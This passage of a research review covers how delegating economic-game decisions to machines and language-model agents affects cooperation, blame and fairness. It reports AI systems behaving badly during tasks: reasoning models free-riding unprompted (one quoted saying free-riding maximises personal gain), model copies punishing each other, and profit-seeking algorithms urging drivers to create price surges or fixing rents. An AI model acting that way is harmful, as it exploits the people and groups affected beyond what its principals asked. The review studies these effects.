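But commitment can also preserve a selfish plan. In the snowdrift game, a driver who has visibly thrown away their shovel leaves the other driver to choose between digging alone and staying stuck. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an ultimatum experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which proposers earned more by using a human delegate whom they could pay to make unfair offers. Responders became more willing to accept those offers. Commitment might therefore explain why cooperation fell in RC Trust's snowdrift game, which a loss of trust does not explain. This explanation is conjecture, and it would hold only if participants expected their partners to give way.

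Commitment can't be the whole explanation for greater cooperation, because people who could reprogram their cars still cooperated more than those who drove themselves. De Melo and colleagues also proposed that programming brings norms of fairness to mind. This is still a hypothesis, because a weaker temptation to act selfishly could produce the same behaviour without any thought about norms. Different tasks may also bring different norms to mind. Someone programming an agent to divide money may think of equal shares, while someone programming an agent to trade may think that a good trader gets the best price.

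### Letting someone else do it

The McShane Group, a consulting firm, has advertised temporary executives who can make a troubled company's unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers aren't resented for them. Bartling and Fischbacher use the advertisement as an example of blame-shifting, in which a person acts through an intermediary to bear less responsibility for a selfish outcome.

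Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested whether intermediaries make outcomes more selfish. In three laboratory experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues' account of the study, principals tended to choose the agents who would give away the least. Nobody had to feel fully responsible for a selfish choice, since the principal had not set the amount and the agent was only doing what the principal wanted.

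Bartling and Fischbacher measured how much blame people assign to someone who delegates. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a possible delegate and two recipients. The dictator could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave the dictator and the delegate 9 points each and the recipients 1 each. The dictator could also let the delegate choose. A recipient could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others. In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time.

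| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose it, but could have delegated to the second player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player chose it after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator chose it, but could have delegated to a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die chose it after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

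Delegating to a person reduced the dictator's punishment by about 70 percent, and delegating to a die reduced it by about 36 percent. The share of dictators who delegated to a person rose from 17 percent when nobody could punish to 56 percent when recipients could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning dictators an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In another group that played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation rose from 53 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second. People can apparently learn to delegate because it earns them more, without becoming less concerned about others.

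Escaping blame did not make outcomes less fair in this experiment. When recipients could punish, 63 percent of outcomes were fair without delegation and 61 percent with it, because most delegates chose the fair split. When nobody could punish, the figures were 35 and 20 percent, but each of those two conditions had only about 35 dictators, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who wants an excuse?

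When there was no punishment, the dictators who delegated seem to have been mostly people who would otherwise have chosen the fair split. Dictators chose the unfair split themselves about equally often whether they could delegate (66 percent) or not (65 percent). But the share who chose the fair split themselves fell from 35 percent to 17 percent when delegation was possible, and another 17 percent delegated.

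Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Who delegates?*, found stronger evidence of this by comparing two dictator games with the same possible payoffs, only one of which allowed delegation. The instructions they registered in *Understanding Delegation in Delegated Dictator Games* (2018) show how they kept delegation from offering any financial advantage. A dictator and a recipient started with $3 each, and the dictator could try to change this to $5 and $1, which succeeded with probability Q. Q was the share of students in another group who had made the same selfish choice for themselves. A dictator who delegated copied the decision of one student from that group, so the chance of the selfish payoffs was again Q.

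For example, if half of that group was selfish, the dictator would get $4 on average and the recipient $2, whether the dictator tried to take the money or delegated. A dictator could guarantee the recipient $3 only by directly choosing to be generous. Yet people who would otherwise have been generous made almost all the choices to delegate, while selfish dictators tended to choose directly. Selfish payoffs became more common overall.

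Recipients did not know what options the dictator had, so delegating could not deflect blame from the dictator. Delegating may instead have made dictators feel less guilty. Some dictators may also have been unsure what was right and copied another student as a guide to what people normally do, which would be closer to following a norm than to avoiding responsibility.

The result helps to explain why prosocial participants were more likely to involve ChatGPT in the dictator game run by Tontrup and Sprigman, since people who don't mind keeping the money don't need an excuse. Participants who saw the AI as more responsible were also more likely to involve it, which is consistent with wanting to share responsibility. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, similarly found that people who chose to decide for themselves gave less than agents did. Hamman and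 colleagues' experiments showed the reverse, so letting another person decide does not always reduce giving. It may matter whether principals can pick an agent for being stingy.

### Can a machine take the blame?

A die is more like a machine than a human delegate is, because it has no intentions and can't be punished. But an owner who tells a machine to take the unfair split has less of an excuse than a dictator who rolls a die. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's choice raised the probability of the unfair outcome, and this predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or intentions. By their measure, an owner who gives an exact selfish instruction to an obedient machine bears all the responsibility, because the instruction makes the outcome certain. An owner who states only a vague goal bears less, because the outcome still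 depends on what the machine does.

Köbis and colleagues argue that many people pass up a dishonest profit because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them have the profit without spelling out the dishonesty. They point to real cases in which people set a broad aim and software met it in a harmful way. Ride-sharing algorithms told to maximise profit urged drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges. A rent-setting algorithm, marketed as taking every opportunity to raise rents, engaged in unlawful price fixing.

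People may be less generous when they have less influence over the result, even if there is no one else to blame. *How Noise Shapes Social Choice* (Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2024) compared people whose choice always took effect with people whose choice was sometimes replaced by a preset outcome. When the preset outcome was likely enough, prosocial participants gave less. They did so whether that outcome was generous or selfish, so they weren't just making up for what the recipient might get anyway. An owner who doubts that a machine will follow a generous instruction might likewise take less care to give one.

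*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) is the most direct test of whether machines help people escape punishment. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether a third person's pay would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant in one condition and, in the other, an algorithm as accurate as the people in the room. The third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do after each possible choice and outcome.

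After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine got an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people in the same condition who had done the task themselves. When the delegate was a human, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

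But a significant result in one condition and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the conditions differ. Based on the published figures, a gap at least this large between the two effects would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time even if the type of delegate made no difference. People who delegated successfully to a machine also got €0.32 more than those who succeeded on their own, though not significantly so. Participants may therefore have slightly favoured using the algorithm whatever the result, rather than excusing its failures.

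The average response to failure was still a reward, so "escaping punishment" here means earning a larger reward. The task also tested puzzle skill, and nobody gained at another person's expense by delegating. Participants did not take much advantage of any leniency either, since 56.2 percent delegated to the machine and 46.1 percent to a person, which was not a significant difference. They were more likely to delegate when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which suggests that many were trying to help the person whose pay was at stake.

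### A simple model

A small model can show how the opposing forces combine. It is an illustration, not an established theory, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a person cooperates when

θ × r × h ≥ s × g.

Here θ is how much they care about others, r is how responsible they feel, and h is the harm that defecting would do to others. Their gain from defecting is g, and s is how strongly that gain stands out. In direct play, r and s are both 1.

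Let h be 4 and g be 2. These values are in the same ratio as the payoffs in the four-player public goods game, where a player who keeps a token gains 0.6 and the other three lose a total of 1.2. The table is for someone with θ = 0.4, and its last column shows how many people would cooperate if θ were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a population.

| How the person decides | θ × r × h | s × g | Choice when θ = 0.4 | Share of population cooperating |
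|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly (r = 1, s = 1) | 1.6 | 2.0 | Defect | 50% |
| In advance, feeling fully responsible (r = 1, s = 0.7) | 1.6 | 1.4 | Cooperate | 65% |
| In advance, feeling half as responsible (r = 0.5, s = 0.7) | 0.8 | 1.4 | Defect | 30% |

The same delegation can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it weakens temptation or responsibility more. Rearranging the condition makes this clearer:

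θ ≥ (s ÷ r) × (g ÷ h).

Delegation affects the ratio of temptation to felt responsibility (s ÷ r), while the payoffs set g ÷ h. If s falls to 0.7, delegation increases cooperation as long as r stays above 0.7. Someone who treats programming as a contest to earn the most might have an s above 1, which would make them more selfish than in direct play even if they felt just as responsible.

The model also fits the finding that otherwise generous people use delegation as an excuse. A person with θ = 0.6 cooperates when deciding directly, because 2.4 is more than 2. If delegating lowers r to 0.5 and s to 0.7, the same person defects, because 1.2 is less than 1.4. Someone with θ = 0.3 defects whether or not they delegate, so they gain nothing from the excuse, while someone with θ = 0.8 cooperates in both cases.

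### Why a shared target changes the result

Delegating to people does not always make groups more selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, who found that delegation helped groups coordinate and contribute more in public goods games where contributions must reach a threshold. Studies of elected representatives have also found benefits.

In a threshold game, a selfish delegate can cost its own principal money. Suppose a group playing the collective-risk dilemma at 90 percent risk needs 2 more units in the last round, and only one player, who has 22 units left, can still pay. Paying leaves that player with 20 units, while refusing leaves an expected 2.2, because there is only a 10 percent chance of keeping the 22. The gain from defecting, g, is therefore −17.8, so even a player who feels no responsibility and cares nothing for others should pay.

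In a dictator game, by contrast, every dollar the delegate keeps from the recipient goes to someone on the principal's side, so blame-shifting should matter more there than in a group that is close to its target. Players in such a group still have a reason to free ride if they expect others to contribute. A machine that follows a fixed table can also miss the target without anyone wanting it to, as Terrucha and colleagues saw in their delegating groups. The model describes what people want to happen and leaves out such mistakes.

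### What could reconcile the experiments

In the model's terms, Terrucha and Köbis's dictators may have given more because instructing a delegate weakened temptation. Tontrup and Sprigman's dictators may have given less because having ChatGPT deliver the money weakened only responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman's control condition, which used a plain program, gives some support to the second explanation, but the first is conjecture.

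The game must matter too, since delegation had the opposite effect in Terrucha and Köbis's three other games. In the model, different payoffs change how many people cooperate but can't reverse the effect of delegation unless they also change s or r. The reversal may therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as a dislike of being taken advantage of.

Over ten rounds, a fixed program can prevent retaliation and keep its owner to a long-term plan, whereas a single encounter has no later rounds in which to retaliate. But De Melo and colleagues found that people who delegated made fairer offers in one-off bargaining too, so preventing retaliation cannot be the only reason delegation increases cooperation. Repeating the whole task has a different effect because it lets people learn what pays, as Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators seem to have done.

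Interfaces probably affect how responsible people feel, which would fit the low honesty of people who set vague goals in the die-roll task. But people may be honest in that task because they dislike lying, not because they are concerned about harming others, and the model has no term for a dislike of lying.

When delegation is voluntary, different kinds of people may choose to delegate in different experiments. Those who delegated in Gawn and Innes's dictator game were mostly generous, while in the die-roll and tax experiments honest people were the most reluctant to delegate. Delegation might appeal to people who give reluctantly because it offers an excuse, which people who are comfortable being honest don't need. No experiment appears to have tested this by measuring the same people in both kinds of task.

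### An experiment to separate the explanations

A public goods game in which the participant moves last could separate the effect of temptation from that of responsibility. The participant would know what the other three players had contributed, and the game would end before anyone could retaliate. The participant would still earn more by keeping every token.

Half the participants would see the others' contributions and then choose their own. The other half would state in advance what they would contribute for each possible average of the others' contributions. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign some people to contribute themselves and others to have a machine contribute for them. If weaker temptation explains the cooperative results, people who decide in advance should contribute more, whether or not they use a machine. If people shift blame to machines, those who use one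 should contribute less, whether or not they decide in advance.

The researchers could then let some machine users set an exact amount and others state a goal, with the same range of contributions available to both. Asking everyone how responsible they felt would show whether vague goals affect contributions by making people feel less responsible. The researchers could also remind some of the people who decide on the spot of what most participants consider fair. If planning ahead raises contributions by bringing norms to mind, the reminder should raise these people's contributions to about the level of those who decide in advance.

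Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose contributions have a standard deviation of 7 tokens, and using a machine changes the effect of deciding in advance by 2 tokens. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each of the four basic groups, or more than 1,500 in total, before adding the goal-setting interface or the reminder.

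## Do language-model agents add selfishness of their own?

A language model told to "be cooperative" in a repeated game still has to decide how to open, how to react when a partner defects, and whether to stop contributing before the end. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* compared strategies for a four-player game lasting only five rounds, and used 961 numbers to describe how each strategy responded to different histories of play. The users in that study supply a single word. A delegate's behaviour therefore reflects both what its principal asked for and what the model tends to do without instructions. To study those tendencies separately, researchers have models play with no principal.

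### Models that reason before they choose

Much of the concern is about reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies with and without reasoning, over 100 runs of each game. In the public goods game, four players each contributed everything or nothing. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each player got back half of their own contribution.

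| Models compared (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated without / with reasoning | Public goods game: cooperated without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

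In every pair, the models cooperated less with reasoning than without it, but Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning. Li and Shirado also found that GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when they had it break the public goods decision into 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore have introduced a selfish aim as well as more reasoning.

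Compared with people, these models look less uniformly selfish. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) puts the usual human cooperation rate in prisoner's dilemma experiments at 20 to 50 percent. Three of the four reasoning models cooperated less than that, while Claude cooperated far more. In the dictator game, the reasoning models gave away between 28 and 42 percent of the money. People give about 28 percent on average, so delegating to one of these models probably would not have made a dictator less generous.

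When Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in the same group for ten rounds, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. Groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 models. A person choosing a delegate by comparing earnings within a mixed group would prefer o1, even though each additional o1 reduced the group's earnings.

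Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Every round, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target.

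People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3, which does not use explicit reasoning, contributed 18.7, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4. The researchers counted any contribution of 5 tokens or less as free riding. By that measure, o1-mini free rode 69 percent of the time, and the four models without explicit reasoning never did.

The prompts explained the rules but gave no goal, so the models had to choose one. An online summary, also titled *Corrupted by Reasoning*, quotes one model's written reasoning that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain is to free-ride". No principal had asked the model to be selfish, although many might have wanted it to be.

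More reasoning did not always lower contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one. But its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round, less than the 40 each copy of the model would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Without punishment, contributions of 12.6 tokens should have raised average earnings to about 47.5, so each copy must have lost about 10 tokens per round because the copies punished one another.

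A model's level of selfishness isn't fixed either. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), o1-mini and o3-mini favoured themselves by default, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, pursued the collective good even when that left it worse off. DeepSeek's models did the same, although they rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran the same games in English and Vietnamese and found that the prompt's wording and language sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did.

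### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

In more recent tests, models often contribute more than people would. When people repeat a public goods game, their contributions usually decline. In the August 2026 benchmark, seven of the 11 models with complete results contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used the same collective-risk dilemma as the Brussels experiment on delegation. Six players start with 40 units each and pay toward a target of 120. The researchers varied the risk of losing everything from zero to certainty. At zero risk, paying costs the player money and helps nobody, yet four of the five models still paid. The table shows the average total each player paid in groups of six identical models. In the last three columns, the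 prompt included the words "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, only cash matters | 10% risk, only cash matters | 90% risk, only cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
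| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a 10 percent risk, players average 36 units each if everyone keeps their money and 20 if everyone pays their fair share. Claude and Gemini still paid the fair share when prompted to care only about cash. A very cautious person might do the same to avoid any chance of ending with nothing, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk. Huynh and colleagues also asked the models separately which plan paid more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but knowing the answer made little difference to how they played.

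Their cooperation therefore looks more like a habit of paying an equal share than concern for the group. Grok's groups always reached the target, but they paid so much that each player could expect to keep only about 5 units. Qwen's groups reached it in just 2 percent of games, because almost all the players paid 2 units per round and then nothing in the last. They were as likely to skip that payment when the group needed it as when it did not. Gemini's groups succeeded in every game, but in only 11 of 30 when Qwen replaced one member. A delegate can ruin a shared project without being told to act selfishly, and apparently without any selfish calculation.

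Each condition had only ten games, and Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the selfish goal. Most of the models are also small, cheap versions. No published study appears to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 in these games.

In the energy-reserve experiment, too, models that took too much may have done so by mistake rather than out of selfishness. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not tell them how much the group could take each round without running the reserve down.

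### From one word to a strategy

Instructions about how selfish to be often had no effect on early language models. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) describes an experiment by Horton in which telling GPT-3 to care only about its own payoff changed the choices of the newest version tested but not those of older ones.

Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", then had it play the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Altruistic and cooperative roles produced the most generous play, selfish and competitive roles the least, and a neutral role fell in between. But the results convincingly supported only three of the researchers' ten predictions, and they varied among three versions of the model. Someone delegating to GPT-3.5 could therefore shift its play in the intended direction but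 couldn't predict by how much.

Newer models still interpret the same instruction differently. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two aggressive strategies played each other, those written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated less than 1 percent of the time, while those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41 percent of the time. A person who asked Gemini for an aggressive strategy would have got a much milder one than they requested.

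Asking the model to improve its work can also make aggressive strategies more successful relative to cooperative ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies initially earned 61 percent as much as its cooperative ones, and 91 percent as much after the model had criticised and rewritten its strategies.

### Why newer models did worse under selfish instructions

In February 2026, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse results for the group when users asked them to put individual gain first. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b. Each model wrote hundreds of strategies, first in words and then as code, so that a person could inspect a strategy before using it. The researchers asked for half to be "collective" and half "exploitative", without defining either word in the prompt. The strategies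 then played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256.

In the public goods game, each player earns 2 points per round if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Groups of exploitative Claude strategies earned the minimum. Groups using Gemini or GPT did no better than all-exploitative groups until most of their members had collective strategies. Groups using DeepSeek R1 did well even when every strategy was meant to be exploitative.

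The newer models did worse partly because they followed the instruction more closely. Willis and colleagues measured the gap between a model's average collective and exploitative strategies, relative to the variation within each set. In the public goods game, the gap was 1.4 for Claude and 0.1 for Mistral, which wrote much the same strategies whatever the prompt asked for. Users who ask Mistral to exploit others therefore do less damage. Claude's responsiveness is a drawback here, as GPT-4's obedience was in the die-roll task.

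Claude's exploitative strategies were also nearly all alike, and they defected consistently. If everyone does this, each owner earns 1 point per round instead of 2. A shrewder selfish player would cooperate for as long as that kept the others cooperating. The word "exploitative" describes a way of treating people, whereas the cash instruction used by Huynh and colleagues describes an aim. Given that aim, GPT-5.6 Luna paid its full share at 90 percent risk, where group success was in its own interest. People who ask a delegate to earn as much as possible may therefore get more cooperation than the exploitative prompts suggest.

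It is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the models' age, because there were only six models and the three newest all use reasoning, while Llama and Mistral don't. DeepSeek R1 also uses reasoning and was the most cooperative under selfish instructions, but its strategies changed the most when the researchers reworded the prompt. Llama and Mistral failed to turn some of their ideas into working code, which probably left them with simpler strategies.

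Some of the failures had little to do with selfishness. In a collective-risk game where half the players had to contribute, GPT 5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its strategies assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds, although the prompt had ruled this out. When other players broke the rota, these strategies punished them by no longer contributing.

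Following instructions closely also helps when the instructions are good. In the harvesting game, where the resource is destroyed if everyone acts selfishly for one round, only Claude achieved the best possible result at every group size, and it did so only when every strategy was collective.

### Users who copy what pays

Selfish delegates can also spread without any user wanting to be more selfish. Suppose three players in a group of four have collective delegates and the fourth has an exploitative one. In the public goods game, the three cooperators earn 1.5 points each and the defector earns 2.5. If the others notice and switch to the delegate that earned more, everyone earns 1 point instead of the 2 they would each earn if all four cooperated.

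Willis and colleagues simulated this process with 512 users, divided equally among the 12 combinations of model and instruction. After every four games, the 64 highest earners kept their delegates. The rest copied other users, favouring those who had earned more, and occasionally switched at random. A run ended when one combination had 75 percent of the users or after 200 rounds of copying. The table shows which combination was most common at the end of 100 runs, and the share of the possible gain from cooperation that users achieved.

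| Game | Most common in groups of 4 | Gain achieved | Most common in groups of 64 | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative Claude (100 runs) | 20% | Exploitative Claude (100 runs) | 12% |
| Collective-risk | Exploitative Claude (50), exploitative GPT (50) | 52% | Exploitative Claude (100) | 20% |
| Harvesting | Collective Gemini (91) | 73% | Exploitative Claude (98) | 5% |

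Larger groups did worse partly because each contribution matters less. A public goods player gets back half a point for every point contributed in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half of all users have collective delegates, about 1 in 16 groups of 4 will, but almost no groups of 64. In the harvesting game, all-cooperator groups earned so much more that other users copied them.

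The simulation assumes that users choose a delegate only by how much it earns them. It leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching, and people who would refuse to exploit others even for a profit. RC Trust's experiments offer some support for the assumption, since people were more likely to delegate again after delegating had earned them more. But in groups of four, no combination reached 75 percent of users, so exploitative delegates did not take over completely even in the two games where they were the most common choice.

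Selection favours cooperation more when players can respond to a particular defector. In pairs, a player can stop cooperating with the one partner who defected, but in a public goods game, withholding cooperation also hurts everyone who cooperated. Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations of 12 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 1,000 rounds at a time. When the attitudes started in equal numbers and no moves were reversed by error, aggressive strategies took over in only 2 to 27 percent of runs. When two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 percent.

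Which model gets copied also depends on which agents it is compared with. Within any collective-risk group, whoever contributes least ends with the most. Huynh and colleagues found that when agents copied successful players in a single group of six, Qwen tended to win. At 90 percent risk, these groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when models were chosen at random. When 30 agents mixed across groups, Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share, won at moderate and high risk. The models in that study had ordinary prompts, so agents had no deliberately exploitative delegates to copy.

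Whether cooperation rises or falls over time can depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment could not show whether selection caused these changes, because the models may have made each new set of strategies more or less cooperative even without selection.

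### The missing principals

The researchers wrote all the instructions in these experiments, so the results don't show what people would have asked for. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the Gemini and GPT groups began to benefit only when most users had asked for collective strategies. Whether real groups would benefit depends on how many people would ask for such strategies, which games between models can't show.

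Using models to imitate the principals would not solve the problem. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a large network. The best match, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But the simulated players differed from one another far less than people did. On a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the models. Simulated principals would therefore leave out many of the unusually greedy or generous people, and one such person can determine whether a group that is one payment short reaches its target.

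## How do other people respond to someone who acts through an AI?

Someone who delegates to an AI agent can contribute more and still leave the group with less, if the other members cut back because they know the agent is a machine. Suppose one of four players in a public goods game switches to an agent that contributes 5 tokens more than the player used to, and each of the other three responds by contributing 2 tokens less. The pot is then 1 token smaller.

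In the early bargaining experiments by de Melo and colleagues, participants offered less to a person's agent than to a person. Yasseri and colleagues point out that people can respond to what a partner does without feeling obliged to repay it. A machine may therefore get less cooperation than a person who behaves the same way.

### When ChatGPT decides for a partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people treat someone when a language model makes that person's decision. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-player games, and the rest judged whether decisions came from people or from ChatGPT. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the payoff. When the researchers disclosed who was deciding, the other player made one choice for a partner who decided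 personally and another for a partner represented by ChatGPT.

Besides the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, participants played a trust game and a coordination game. In the trust game, a sender can pass 2 units of money to a partner, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

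| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Amount offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |
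| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

All these differences were statistically significant, though the change in the smallest acceptable offer was tiny. Each participant answered for both kinds of partner, which makes the comparison precise but may have encouraged some people to treat the two differently.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) calculated how much these reactions alone would reduce earnings in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an earlier version of the paper. If two people each behaved as though the other were ChatGPT, their average earnings would fall by about 3 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 10 percent in the ultimatum game.

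But ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so average earnings in those games rose when it took part. Most of the benefit went to the player without AI support. In this prisoner's dilemma, players get 5 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 point and the defector gets 8. Two people who each cooperate 56 percent of the time average 4.37 points. If ChatGPT takes over for one of them and the other cooperates 49 percent of the time, the person it plays for averages 2.96 points and the other player averages 6.53.

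Only 0.28 points of the principal's loss comes from the machine penalty. The rest comes from a delegate that cooperates even with people who defect. The pair still cooperates more overall, because ChatGPT's cooperation outweighs the 7-percentage-point drop in the partner's cooperation. A delegate that made its principal only 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate would not make up for that drop.

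People did not seem to penalise partners for choosing to delegate. They were about as prosocial when a partner had chosen to use ChatGPT as when the computer had assigned it at random. They also treated partners no better when ChatGPT had been personalised using the partner's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, even though they thought this version reflected the partner somewhat better.

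### When people are unsure who is deciding

In another condition, participants could secretly delegate to ChatGPT. Their partners made a single choice without knowing whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, and behaved much as they did toward people.

When delegation was secret, participants treated their partners about as well as they treated people who had chosen not to delegate, even though they expected others to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the choices into an index, with higher values for choices that tend to raise payoffs. Without personalisation, the index averaged 0.71 toward people who had chosen not to delegate and 0.63 toward ChatGPT when a partner had delegated openly. About 41 percent of decisions went to ChatGPT when delegation was secret, so an average weighted by that share would be about 0.68. The actual average under secret delegation was 0.71. Participants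 may have given their partners the benefit of the doubt to avoid treating a person unfairly.

Participants delegated 38 percent of decisions when their partners would know they had delegated, slightly less than when their partners would not know. The rate depended much more on the game than on disclosure. With disclosure, it ranged from 24 percent in the stag hunt to 51 percent for the decision whether to send money in the trust game. These figures may overstate people's interest in delegating, because those who decided for themselves also had to write a short justification.

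The independent raters had difficulty recognising ChatGPT's decisions. When shown one human decision and one by ChatGPT, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. ChatGPT's constant cooperation in that game helped them identify its decisions. They did better when they could also read the written justifications, because ChatGPT's were more technical.

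The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. Participants got no feedback between games, so they were reacting to what they believed about the machine, and experience might have changed those beliefs.

### When others might ask an AI for advice

Someone who consults an AI can ignore its advice and is still responsible for the decision, so consulting might provoke less of a reaction than delegating. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) found in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* that even the possibility of consultation can reduce cooperation.

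In their experiment, run from the University of Bonn in April 2026, participants played a one-off public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half learned that the same ban applied to everyone in their group. The others learned that it did not apply to everyone, so some members might be using AI to help them decide. People who knew the ban covered everyone contributed 9.53 tokens on average, while those who knew it did not contributed 7.39, about 22 percent less.

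That estimate is imprecise because contributions varied so much. The data are compatible with a true fall of anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 tokens.

Participants did not expect significantly lower contributions from people who might use AI. But they thought such people would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, 6.61 tokens compared with 8.64 for people who could not use AI. They also felt less close to them, at 5 on an 11-point scale compared with 6.2. Most participants in both conditions still gave more when others gave more, but those whose partners might use AI matched their partners' contributions less closely. This looks more like a weaker sense of obligation than a fear of free riders.

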